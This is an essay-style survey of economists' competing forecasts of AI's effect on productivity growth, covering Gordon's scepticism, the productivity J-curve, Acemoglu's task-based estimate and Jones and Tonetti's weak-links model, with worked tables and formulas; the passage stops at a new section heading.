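Gordon had not changed his mind by March 2025, when he told Marketplace, "It's not going to be a revolution" (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*). He expected AI to raise productivity, but not in the way electricity or computers had. He considered smartphones and apps minor compared with the change from horses to trucks or from trains to aeroplanes. He also doubted that AI could automate a large enough share of tasks to make much difference to the whole economy.

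Gordon makes the same argument about computers. Word processors and spreadsheets greatly reduced the cost of some office tasks, but the gains ended once most offices had them. If AI also changes mainly office work, he would expect another modest or temporary gain. His argument weakens as AI takes on more kinds of work.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey has reached a forecast similar to Gordon's from a very different starting point. In 2013 he and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk from computers, and Gordon called them the most vocal of the job alarmists. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that Americans would be lucky to get even a repeat of the short computer boom. He thinks this is because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided, not because AI is weak.

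### Better tools for science

Gordon's best-known opponent on the future of invention is Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at the same university who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Mokyr argues that science moves faster when scientists get better instruments, as it did after the invention of the telescope and the microscope. Researchers today have far better computers and laboratory equipment than anything the inventors of 1870–1970 had. He thinks technology could change life as much in the foreseeable future as it has in the century and a half since the American Civil War.

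In his reply, Gordon took "foreseeable" to mean 50 years. Productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1865, so fitting 150 years of growth into 50 would require growth of 6% a year, more than twice the rate of 1920–70. He also doubted that the fields Mokyr favoured would raise output per hour by much. Solar panels and wind turbines, for example, reduce the labour needed to generate electricity but not the labour needed to repair power lines.

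The calculation is a fair answer to Mokyr if productivity is the right measure of change, but Mokyr was writing about life in general. A cure for dementia could transform old age and barely affect output per hour. Gordon could also be wrong even if Mokyr is far too optimistic. If productivity grew 3% a year, it would grow as much in the next 50 years as it did in the previous 75.

Mokyr does not treat progress as automatic, either. In a November 2026 episode of Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, he worried less about AI than about the social and political institutions around it.

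More fundamentally, no study of past inventions can rule out a new kind. Gordon judged AI by "progress thus far", and the same test would have led an observer in 1900 to dismiss electric motors. He quotes the economist Solomon Fabricant, who wrote in 1961 that there was "little question" that productivity growth had sped up after the First World War. Fabricant was right about the past, but the boom ended about a decade later. Gordon could likewise be right about the slowdown so far and wrong to expect it to continue. But the mere possibility of a new kind of invention is a weak basis for a forecast, and people who expect one from AI need to show that it can do things earlier software could not.

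### What the 2020s have changed

By that standard Gordon's description of AI is now out of date, because he was writing about programs that recognised speech and recommended books. Andrew McAfee describes a more recent system in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a 2026 post on the blog geekway. He asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whether AI had written essentially all of Claude Cowork, one of the company's products, and Amodei said yes. Erik Brynjolfsson, who has bet Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s, told Marketplace that customer service agents became up to 34% more productive with a language model. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Slow growth during twenty years of simpler AI is weak evidence about what these systems will do.

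There is also some recent evidence against Gordon's forecast of slow growth. Output per hour rose by 2.7% in 2024, well above the rate of the 2010s. Gordon's own later work with Hassan Sayed suggests that part of the weakness of the 2010s may have been temporary. A lasting pickup would count against his forecast even if AI had nothing to do with it, because the forecast covers growth from all sources.

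It is not yet clear that the pickup in productivity growth will last. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, attributes most of the large swing in productivity during the pandemic to measurement effects, so the first years of the decade are poor evidence for either side. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the more recent gains largely to firms shedding workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021, which can raise productivity only until the surplus workers are gone.

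Gordon's doubts about AI's reach have held up better. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, finds that adoption is growing quickly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on national productivity to be small so far and think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Better models have not removed the headwinds either. Even if AI speeds up office work, the United States will still have an ageing workforce and little left to gain from sending more people to high school.

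## The case that AI's gains are delayed

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson agree with Gordon that productivity has grown slowly, but they expect growth to pick up. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019) compares the AI of the 2010s with computers before 1995, which already worked but which most firms had not yet learned to use well. A general-purpose technology raises national output only after firms have bought enough of it and changed their work to suit it. Until then, productivity can grow slowly even when the technology is impressive. Gains that are easy to foresee may therefore take a long time to arrive.

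Brynjolfsson and colleagues preferred this explanation to three others. Hopes for AI might be too high, as Gordon thinks. Statisticians might be missing the gains, though Syverson's own calculations had made that unlikely. Or the gains might go to a few firms that waste much of them competing with each other. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were ad targeting and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that the best firms had pulled further ahead, but doubted that this kind of competition wasted enough to cancel the benefits.

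They also tested how well growth in output per hour over one ten-year period predicts growth over the next, using American data since 1948. The earlier period explained less than 1% of the variation in the later one. They estimated that growth of 1.1% a year in one decade predicts about 2.0% a year in the next, and growth of 3% predicts about 2.2%. This weakens the case for permanent stagnation, but it is not evidence of a coming boom. Seventy years of data also contain only a handful of separate decades.

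Their optimism therefore depends on what AI can do. In 2016 about 3.5 million Americans drove for a living. If driverless vehicles let 1.5 million people do the same work, the private economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million, a 1.7% gain in output per worker. Spread over ten years, that would add 0.17 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Automating 60% of call-centre work would raise output per worker by about another 1% in total.

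Part of the delay is the time it takes to build up equipment. Computers reached their long-run share of American business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Firms also need time to change how they work. Those that install enterprise-planning systems, which manage things like orders and stock, almost always spend several times as much on redesigning work and training staff as on hardware and software.

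### The productivity J-curve

Redesigned processes, training, data and know-how are intangible capital, and official statistics do not count most of it as investment. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth while firms are building this capital and overstate it when they use it.

During the building phase, a firm pays employees to organise data, write new procedures and learn a new system. Statisticians count these hours as an input but do not count what the employees build as output, although they would count a warehouse. Measured TFP is therefore too low. Later, the new procedures help the firm sell more. Statisticians count the extra sales but not the intangible capital that helped produce them, so measured TFP is too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

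Suppose an insurer has 100 employees, who each handle $100,000 of claims a year. Labour is its only counted input. In year 1 it moves ten employees from claims to building an AI system and retraining their colleagues. Assume the system is worth what it cost to build, never wears out, and from year 2 produces extra output worth 20% of its cost each year.

| Year | Staff on claims | Sales, $m | Uncounted investment, $m | Uncounted capital input, $m | Measured TFP | Correct TFP |
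|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 92 | 100 |
| 3 | 95 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 99 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 10.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 105 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 10.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 105 | 100 |

Measured TFP is sales divided by labour input, which stays at $10 million. Correct TFP adds the new investment to output and the use of the existing system to inputs. In year 3, correct TFP is (9.9 + 0.5) / (10 + 0.4) = 1, the same as in year 0.

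Correct TFP never changes because the firm has turned some of its labour into capital and earned a return on it. Output per worker is 5% higher at the end, but the gain comes from capital deepening. Measured TFP falls by 10%, rises by 17% over the next three years and then stops growing. If AI had also made the firm 3% more efficient, correct TFP would end at 103 and measured TFP at 108. Some of the measured TFP growth in a boom like this is a return on earlier uncounted investment, so it overstates how quickly technology is improving.

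For a whole economy, the error is:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (s_K × growth of the intangible stock) − (s_I × growth of intangible investment)

Here s_K is the income from uncounted capital as a share of output, and s_I is uncounted investment as a share of output. Measured growth is too low when firms are rapidly increasing their uncounted investment. The error disappears once both investment and the capital stock stop growing.

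For example, companies invested about $80 billion in driverless vehicles between 2014 and 2017, when few consumers could use one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that this spending, if it had all paid for labour, would have reduced measured growth in output per hour by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### Estimating hidden capital from share prices

Statisticians cannot easily value a firm's procedures, but investors put a price on the whole firm. In 2002, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that an extra dollar's worth of computers went with about $10 more in market value among otherwise similar firms. The other $9 presumably reflects assets that came with the computers, such as trained staff and better processes.

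In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson apply this reasoning to the American economy. They use market values to estimate how much intangible investment accompanied spending on software and hardware, then recalculate TFP with that investment added to output and the accumulated intangible capital counted as an input. By the end of 2017, their corrected TFP level was 15.9% above the official one. This implies that firms had, on balance, put more uncounted work into computer-related capital than they had yet got out of it, like the insurer in its first three years.

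Syverson's earlier test of measurement error concerned benefits to consumers, whereas the J-curve concerns investment inside firms.

The correction probably explains only part of the productivity slowdown. After the computer boom ended around 2004, TFP growth was about 1.3 percentage points a year lower than during the boom. Even if the whole 15.9% gap had opened between the end of 2004 and the end of 2017, it would have hidden about 1.1 points of growth a year. Firms had been investing heavily in computers since well before 2004, so the true figure is probably much lower.

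The estimate also assumes that share prices are a good guide to the value of what firms own. A high price may instead reflect a lack of competition, overly optimistic investors, or good managers who also buy more computers. The estimate counts several dollars of hidden capital for each dollar of computers, so any error in that ratio has a large effect on the result.

### AI in American factories

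In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in AI itself. The team, which includes Brynjolfsson, worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers. They studied AI that predates generative AI and was used for tasks such as inspecting products, scheduling maintenance and forecasting sales. About 23% of plants used any of it in 2021.

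The researchers scored each business on how much AI it used. The effects below are for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. In a sample of about 28,500 plants, heavier users of AI seemed more productive before the researchers adjusted for size, industry, equipment, management and other differences. After the adjustment, they had 1.33% lower TFP. In a separate sample of about 55,000 firms, the researchers compared each firm in 2012 and 2017 and found that adopting AI went with a productivity loss of about 2%.

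They also report a much larger loss of 44%, which needs more caution. It comes from comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with other plants. Plants without this barrier used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and were less productive. The estimate attributes the whole productivity gap to this small difference in AI use, which multiplies the gap about twelvefold, along with the effect of any other difference between the plants. The researchers found no significant productivity gap in two types of plant where the barrier did not affect AI use, which is some reassurance that other differences did not cause the gap. But they say that the 44% applies only to marginal adopters, about 3% of plants, and should not be taken as typical.

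The losses seem to have been real, not just the kind of accounting error described by the J-curve model. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants also abandoned some good management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers. The researchers estimate that abandoning these practices accounts for roughly half of the productivity loss at plants more than 25 years old.

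The evidence of recovery is weaker. Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, adding an extra 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in sales and 0.3% in output per worker. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the 0.3% gain is smaller than the loss of about 2%, and the average adopter had apparently not fully recovered by 2021.

Younger firms did much better. The study's coefficients imply that firms less than about 13 years old had no initial loss, while a 25-year-old firm lost about 2%. Over the next four years, the newest firms gained about 2% in output per worker for each standard deviation of AI use, compared with 0.3% for a 25-year-old firm. Firms trying to expand into new markets also lost less.

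Even these gains may be overstated, because the follow-up includes only firms that survived until 2021, and stronger firms may have adopted AI sooner. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their long-run estimates are probably too high. They also cannot say how long after adoption the gains begin, since they do not know the year each firm adopted AI.

### What would prove the theory wrong?

People can explain any lack of gains as a delay. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), for example, places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J-curve because firms adopted the tools before they had good enough specifications, checks and oversight. That may be right, but someone could give the same explanation for a tool that never produces gains. The insurer's accounts for year 1 would look the same whether its new system later produced gains or turned out to be useless.

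Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson write that "there is no assurance that the adjustments will be successful" and cite evidence that firms' attempts at change on this scale usually fail. Still, their theory makes several predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Firms' gains from computers peaked about seven years after they invested in them. Generative AI tools spread from late 2022, so if AI follows the same pattern, firms that adopted them seriously in 2023 should be well ahead of similar firms by about 2030. If the gains are no larger after seven years than after one, AI is not following that pattern.

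The gains should also be largest in firms that redesign their work and retrain their staff. If firms that only buy subscriptions do just as well, a lack of intangible capital was not what held AI back. The evidence against the theory would be even stronger if firms that reorganise thoroughly still gained nothing.

The J-curve can explain a few years of weak productivity growth much more easily than several decades of it, because uncounted investment must keep rising to keep hiding growth. To hide one percentage point of TFP growth in a year, uncounted investment must rise by at least 1% of output that year. Hiding a point a year for a decade would require a total rise of about 10% of output, which should be visible in how firms use their employees' time and in what they pay consultants and trainers.

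Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon that productivity growth will exceed 1.8% a year in the 2020s sets a deadline for gains to appear in national figures. Winning the bet would not prove the theory, because growth could speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. According to The Decoder, Brynjolfsson wrote in early 2026 that the United States was moving from investment into a "harvest phase". This claim makes the theory easier to test, because weak growth in the following years would be harder to blame on firms still investing.

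Any deadline also needs a fixed starting point, because resetting it with each new generation of AI could postpone the deadline forever. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson first applied the theory to AI before large language models became common.

### Could the wait be shorter this time?

AI should spread faster than electric motors did, because businesses can use much of it on computers and networks they already have. By 2021, 91% of the manufacturing plants in the Census survey had digitised at least some of their information, and 65% used some form of predictive analytics.

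AI systems can also share what they learn. When one driverless car meets an unusual situation, its maker can use the data to improve the whole fleet, whereas each factory manager had to learn how to arrange machines around electric motors. AI can do some of the reorganisation too, such as writing software to connect a company's old systems.

AI might be a second wave of the computer revolution, in which case firms have already done some of the groundwork. American productivity grew slowly for about 25 years after 1890, as electric motors and combustion engines began to spread. It sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed until 1932, then grew by 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. Syverson draws on this record to argue that gains can come in waves. But it is only one precedent, and the growth after 1933 coincided with the recovery from the Great Depression.

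AI's gains may also take a long time to arrive. Established firms are often slow to change because they are good at their existing way of working. Retailers understood the potential of the internet in the late 1990s, but online sales were 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and took about two decades to approach 10%. Companies had to build warehouses and delivery networks, and customers had to change their habits. Better AI would not remove all such delays.

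The pace of AI development could prolong the adjustment. A firm that redesigns its work around one generation of AI may have to do so again when the next can handle different tasks. It would keep paying for retraining and new procedures, and might never have a long period of using what it had built.

AI's gains could also depend on new firms replacing old ones. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson cite research finding that American firms more than five years old contribute little to productivity growth as a group, because gains in some are offset by losses in others. The Census evidence that AI helped young manufacturers most is consistent with this. If AI's largest gains go to companies that are still small or do not yet exist, those gains will show up in national figures only as the companies grow and take business from older ones.

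## The case that unautomated work keeps AI's gains small

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues expect national productivity growth to speed up once firms have reorganised around AI. Other economists doubt that it will speed up much even then, because people will still have to do some of the work, and that work will limit the overall gains.

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read their scans. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses this example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Radiologists do more than read scans, so even if software reads scans instantly, they still have to do the rest of the job. Economists call these remaining tasks weak links. The idea comes partly from the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened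 because a few rubber seals failed in the cold.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT adds up the likely savings on tasks that AI can do and gets a small total. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti instead ask how much the tasks AI cannot do would hold back the economy if everything else were free.

### Acemoglu's sum

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's effect on TFP with one multiplication:

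TFP gain = share of output in tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem. If bookkeeping takes up 2% of the economy's resources and software cuts its cost by 10%, the economy can keep the same books and use the 0.2% of resources it saves to make something else, which raises output by about 0.2%. The formula works well for small savings but can be inaccurate for very large ones, because a task's share of the economy changes as the task gets cheaper.

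Acemoglu estimates that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, could in principle do or help with about 20% of the economy's work. He assumes that within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of that work, or 4.6% of the total. In early experiments, AI reduced the labour needed for writing and customer service by an average of 27%, and he applies that figure to the affected tasks. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.

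0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

TFP would therefore be 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the total to about 0.55% because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check, and he expects AI to help less with harder ones. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, since firms would also invest in AI equipment. But a gain this small would not be detectable in the national figures, where a routine revision can change growth by a tenth of a percentage point.

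### Why others get more from the same formula

Philippe Aghion, a 2025 Nobel laureate in economics, thinks Acemoglu chose his inputs too cautiously. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula. With Xavier Jaravel, they later reported a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, the three call the median a lower bound because it leaves out AI's potential to automate research. They also estimate a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 points by analogy with earlier technological revolutions, but that assumes AI is comparable to them, which Gordon disputes.

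In *Miracle or Myth?*, Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, add forecasts of how quickly each industry will adopt AI. They also account for industries buying from one another, so that savings in one lower costs in the next. They estimate that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth. A later version raised the range to 0.3 to 0.9, according to the abstract reproduced in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). Goldman Sachs had been more optimistic in 2023, when it judged that AI could automate a quarter of American work tasks. It forecast that once AI was in wide use, annual growth in output per hour would be about 1.5 points higher for a decade.

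The first row below uses Acemoglu's numbers, and each other row changes one or two of them to show which inputs matter.

| Share of work AI could affect | Part of it that is profitable | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 100% | 34% | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| 40% | 100% | 37% | 14.8% | 1.5 |

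Dropping the profitability filter multiplies the gain by more than four and brings it into the OECD's range. To reach the median estimate from Aghion and his co-authors, AI would also have to cut costs by about a third instead of a seventh. Only gains close to Goldman's estimate require assuming that AI can reach more of the economy.

Acemoglu's weakest input is his 23% filter, which comes from research by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, software that interprets images. A bakery that wants cameras to check its dough has to pay for a system built for that purpose, and the saving may not cover the cost. A single language model, by contrast, serves millions of customers, and a firm can try it for the price of a subscription.

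Newer evidence raises both the share of tasks that pass the profitability filter and the savings on each. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those in a January 2026 study by Anthropic of how people use its model Claude. Both cover a little under a fifth of wages. In the experiments Acemoglu used, which date from 2022 and 2023, an hour's task typically took about 45 minutes with AI, compared with about six minutes in the Claude conversations. Anthropic also applied no profitability filter, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. It estimated a gain of 1.8 points a year, or between 0.7 and 1.2 after adjustments.

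Cutting an hour's work to 45 minutes saves 25%, and cutting it to six minutes saves 90%, or 3.6 times as much. Leaving out the filter for how often firms will use AI accounts for another factor of about four. Together, these differences would raise Acemoglu's figure roughly fourteenfold, to about 0.9 points a year, so the disagreement is almost entirely about how much AI saves and how often firms will use it.

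Both sets of inputs are biased. The experiments Acemoglu used tested models that are weak by current standards. Claude's users bring it the tasks it does well, and using AI for a task a few times doesn't automate it. The answer probably lies well above 0.07 points and below 1.8, a wide range that still excludes an effect too small to notice.

### What Acemoglu says now

Acemoglu's forecast has barely changed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected TFP to rise by about 0.55% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating around 5% of tasks and GDP rising by 1% to 1.5%. He said that automation pays only when machines are much cheaper or better than people, and that the cost of fitting them into a business can use up a small saving. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’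 from AI will take longer than tech expects* that two months earlier Acemoglu had rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years.

He does not rule out large gains, but he told Lichtenberg that for those "we really, really need something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can. He thinks current models still do badly at work that depends on reading a situation or connecting distant facts. His forecast would have to rise if AI became reliable at such work.

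Acemoglu would also like AI to let workers offer new services, a benefit his formula mostly leaves out. He gives the example of podcasts, which greatly increased the demand for news. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that a paper that claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy should not set aside new tasks and faster research, which could matter most. This is a fair criticism of the scope of Acemoglu's paper, but it doesn't show that the gains from cheaper existing tasks are larger than he estimated.

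### How much can free software add?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the far more generous assumption that machines can do some tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, and total output in their model still rises only modestly.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, tasks work like ingredients in a fixed recipe, and extra flour is useless without more eggs. If σ is 1 or higher, an unlimited supply of any single task is enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. In their model, output Y depends on the amount of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, as follows:

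Y^(−k) = a₁Y₁^(−k) + a₂Y₂^(−k) + …, where k = (1−σ)/σ

The a's are fixed weights. Each term's fraction of the sum is also the share of national income that goes to that task. If AI supplies a task without limit, its term shrinks to zero, because the exponent is negative. When AI does this for tasks that earn a share s of income, the sum falls to 1−s of its old value, and output has to rise by the factor:

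(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is −1, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% (1/0.98). Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this goes to this cognitive work, which makes s one third. With σ at 0.3, unlimited free work of this kind would raise GDP by 19%.

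The table gives the factor by which output would grow for several values of σ. The last column is for the case where AI automates 95% of the economy.

| σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (33%) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

The gain from free software is small whatever the value of σ, but the gain for cognitive work rises from 19% to more than 200% as σ goes from 0.3 to 0.75.

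Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for thinking that σ, which measures how easily tasks substitute for one another, is low. The first is that estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour are low. One review of the research puts the figure at 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. In the model these figures are an upper limit on σ, because they include the effect of handing new tasks to machines. The second reason is that the share of business income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown immensely. If tasks substituted easily for one another, that share would have kept rising as computing got cheaper.

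The falling share is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it is consistent with both 0.3 and 0.6. It also comes from machines that did a limited set of tasks. If AI's share of income rises steadily as its price falls, then either σ is higher than Jones and Tonetti assume or AI is spreading quickly to new tasks. Growth should be faster in either case.

The 19% estimate also assumes that the displaced half of the workforce does no other work, because the calculation holds the amount of every other task fixed. If those workers all moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the labour on those tasks would double, and the same model with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining half a workforce as electricians and nurses would take a long time, so 19% may be closer to the early effect and 48% to a later one.

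### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti test the model on the past. They argue that replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to TFP on the day it happens, because a firm switches at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards. The person would have become slightly better at the task over the next twenty years, while the machine becomes much better. This gives a way of splitting up TFP growth:

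TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at no more than −0.1% a year and machines' lead over people at no less than 3.6 points. Capital's share averaged 0.35, which gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, matching measured TFP growth.

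They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. TFP growth would have been 87% lower, because the old machines would have become so productive that their tasks cost almost nothing, and nearly all spending would have gone to human work, which improves slowly. For motor vehicles, retail and software, where the hypothetical freeze starts in 1987, growth would have been 50% to 57% lower. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, Balsinde (2026) attributes around half of past growth to automation.

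The figure's reliability depends on how fast firms really automated, which nobody had measured. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what fraction of each was automated in each decade. It estimated that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about 81% in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, the lead of machines over people that Jones and Tonetti can establish shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and their method no longer shows that automation mattered much. The result also depends on σ. The loss from the freeze is 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when σ is 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that TFP fell for seventy years. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results.

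The general point holds up better than the percentage. Gains shrink as we keep improving the same machines, so long-run growth has come from using machines for more kinds of work. On that view, AI's effect on growth will depend more on how many other tasks it takes over than on how good it becomes at programming.

### Slow and fast futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti model automation as a feedback loop. More output pays for more research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and output grows again. Weak links slow each round of the loop.

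They run the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 points a year faster than people. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

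For each speed they try three endings. Machines may eventually do everything, and growth then explodes. People may keep 3% of tasks for good, and growth then falls back towards half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. Or the human share may keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. At the slow speed, these endings are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

The slow version is less tame than it looks. Its long-run growth rate, with the human share of tasks shrinking towards zero, depends on a number Φ that measures how strongly the loop feeds itself:

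long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 and assume that the population grows 1% a year, so growth reaches 19% a year in the very distant future. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and at 1 or above growth has no limit. Estimates made with ChatGPT's help are too imprecise to distinguish 0.90 from 1. In the fast version, Φ is about 2, mainly because machines take over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%.

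The results have also changed from draft to draft. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft had incomes 19% above trend by 2060 and no version based on the computer industry. The March draft lowered the income gain to 13% and added that faster version, which moved the earliest possible growth explosion from a couple of centuries away to a few decades away. In Jones's slides from May, growth on the fast path reaches 13% by 2040.

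Jones and Tonetti regard the two speeds as extremes, not forecasts, and expect something in between. The fast one begins at 4.2% growth a year, about twice the long-run American average, so the actual economy is already growing more slowly.

### Replies to the weak-links model

Dominic Coey observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that little in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. New ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas in a real economy investors would pay researchers to automate a task that held up everything else, because doing so would be extremely valuable. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. Whether fast automation could overcome the bottlenecks in research is a separate dispute. Coey suggests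 adding digital workers, whose number could grow with investment, since the slow growth of human labour is the main constraint.

These are sensible criticisms, and Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them. The criticism about incentives is the hardest to answer, but it has limits. Removing bottlenecks has always been valuable, and the historical data already reflect people's efforts to do so. For the criticism to hold, firms would have to become better at finding and automating weak links than they have been.

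Another complaint is that the model has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor guided by satellite. They avoid adding new tasks because, when every task is essential, a longer list can make output fall. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, which gave many of the same predictions.

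This argument leaves out reorganisation that removes a task altogether. Online shops do without cashiers, and factory owners who put a motor on every machine got rid of the shafts and belts, along with the work of maintaining them. If AI lets firms redesign production around the tasks it does badly, those tasks will limit productivity less than a fixed list of tasks implies. It is unclear how often firms can do this, and the long wait for gains from computers suggests that they are slow to find such designs.

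Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of the model but rejects its timing. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, so growth depends on how soon machines can do general work. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people seem likely to keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these jobs the economy needs to grow. He bases this on how quickly the tasks AI can complete are getting longer and on robots that learn many skills instead of one. Energy and similar limits would then be the weak links.

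McCluskey's forecast depends on robots, which can't spread nearly as fast as software because they have to be manufactured, installed and repaired. Growth of 30% would need an enormous stock of robots within about a decade. But he is right that past rates of automation are poor evidence about a technology that can learn new tasks without engineers redesigning it for each one. He and Jones disagree mostly about when capable AI will arrive, whereas the experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) differed mainly over its economic effects.

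### What Jones himself expects

Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He is cautious partly because American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. He suspects that great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) is also cautious, and adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources.

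In Jones's summary, growth could explode, "but slowly". He points to driverless cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American military's research agency held a desert race for them in 2005. But he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

In his formula, the effect on growth depends heavily on the pace of automation. With σ at 0.3, an unlimited free supply of 95% of the economy's tasks makes output 3.6 times as large, and 99% makes it 7.2 times as large. Spread over a century, the 7.2-fold gain adds about 2% a year to growth. If machines took over the same tasks in 25 years, it would add about 8% a year, even with the weak links still in place.

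## The case that AI differs from earlier digital technology

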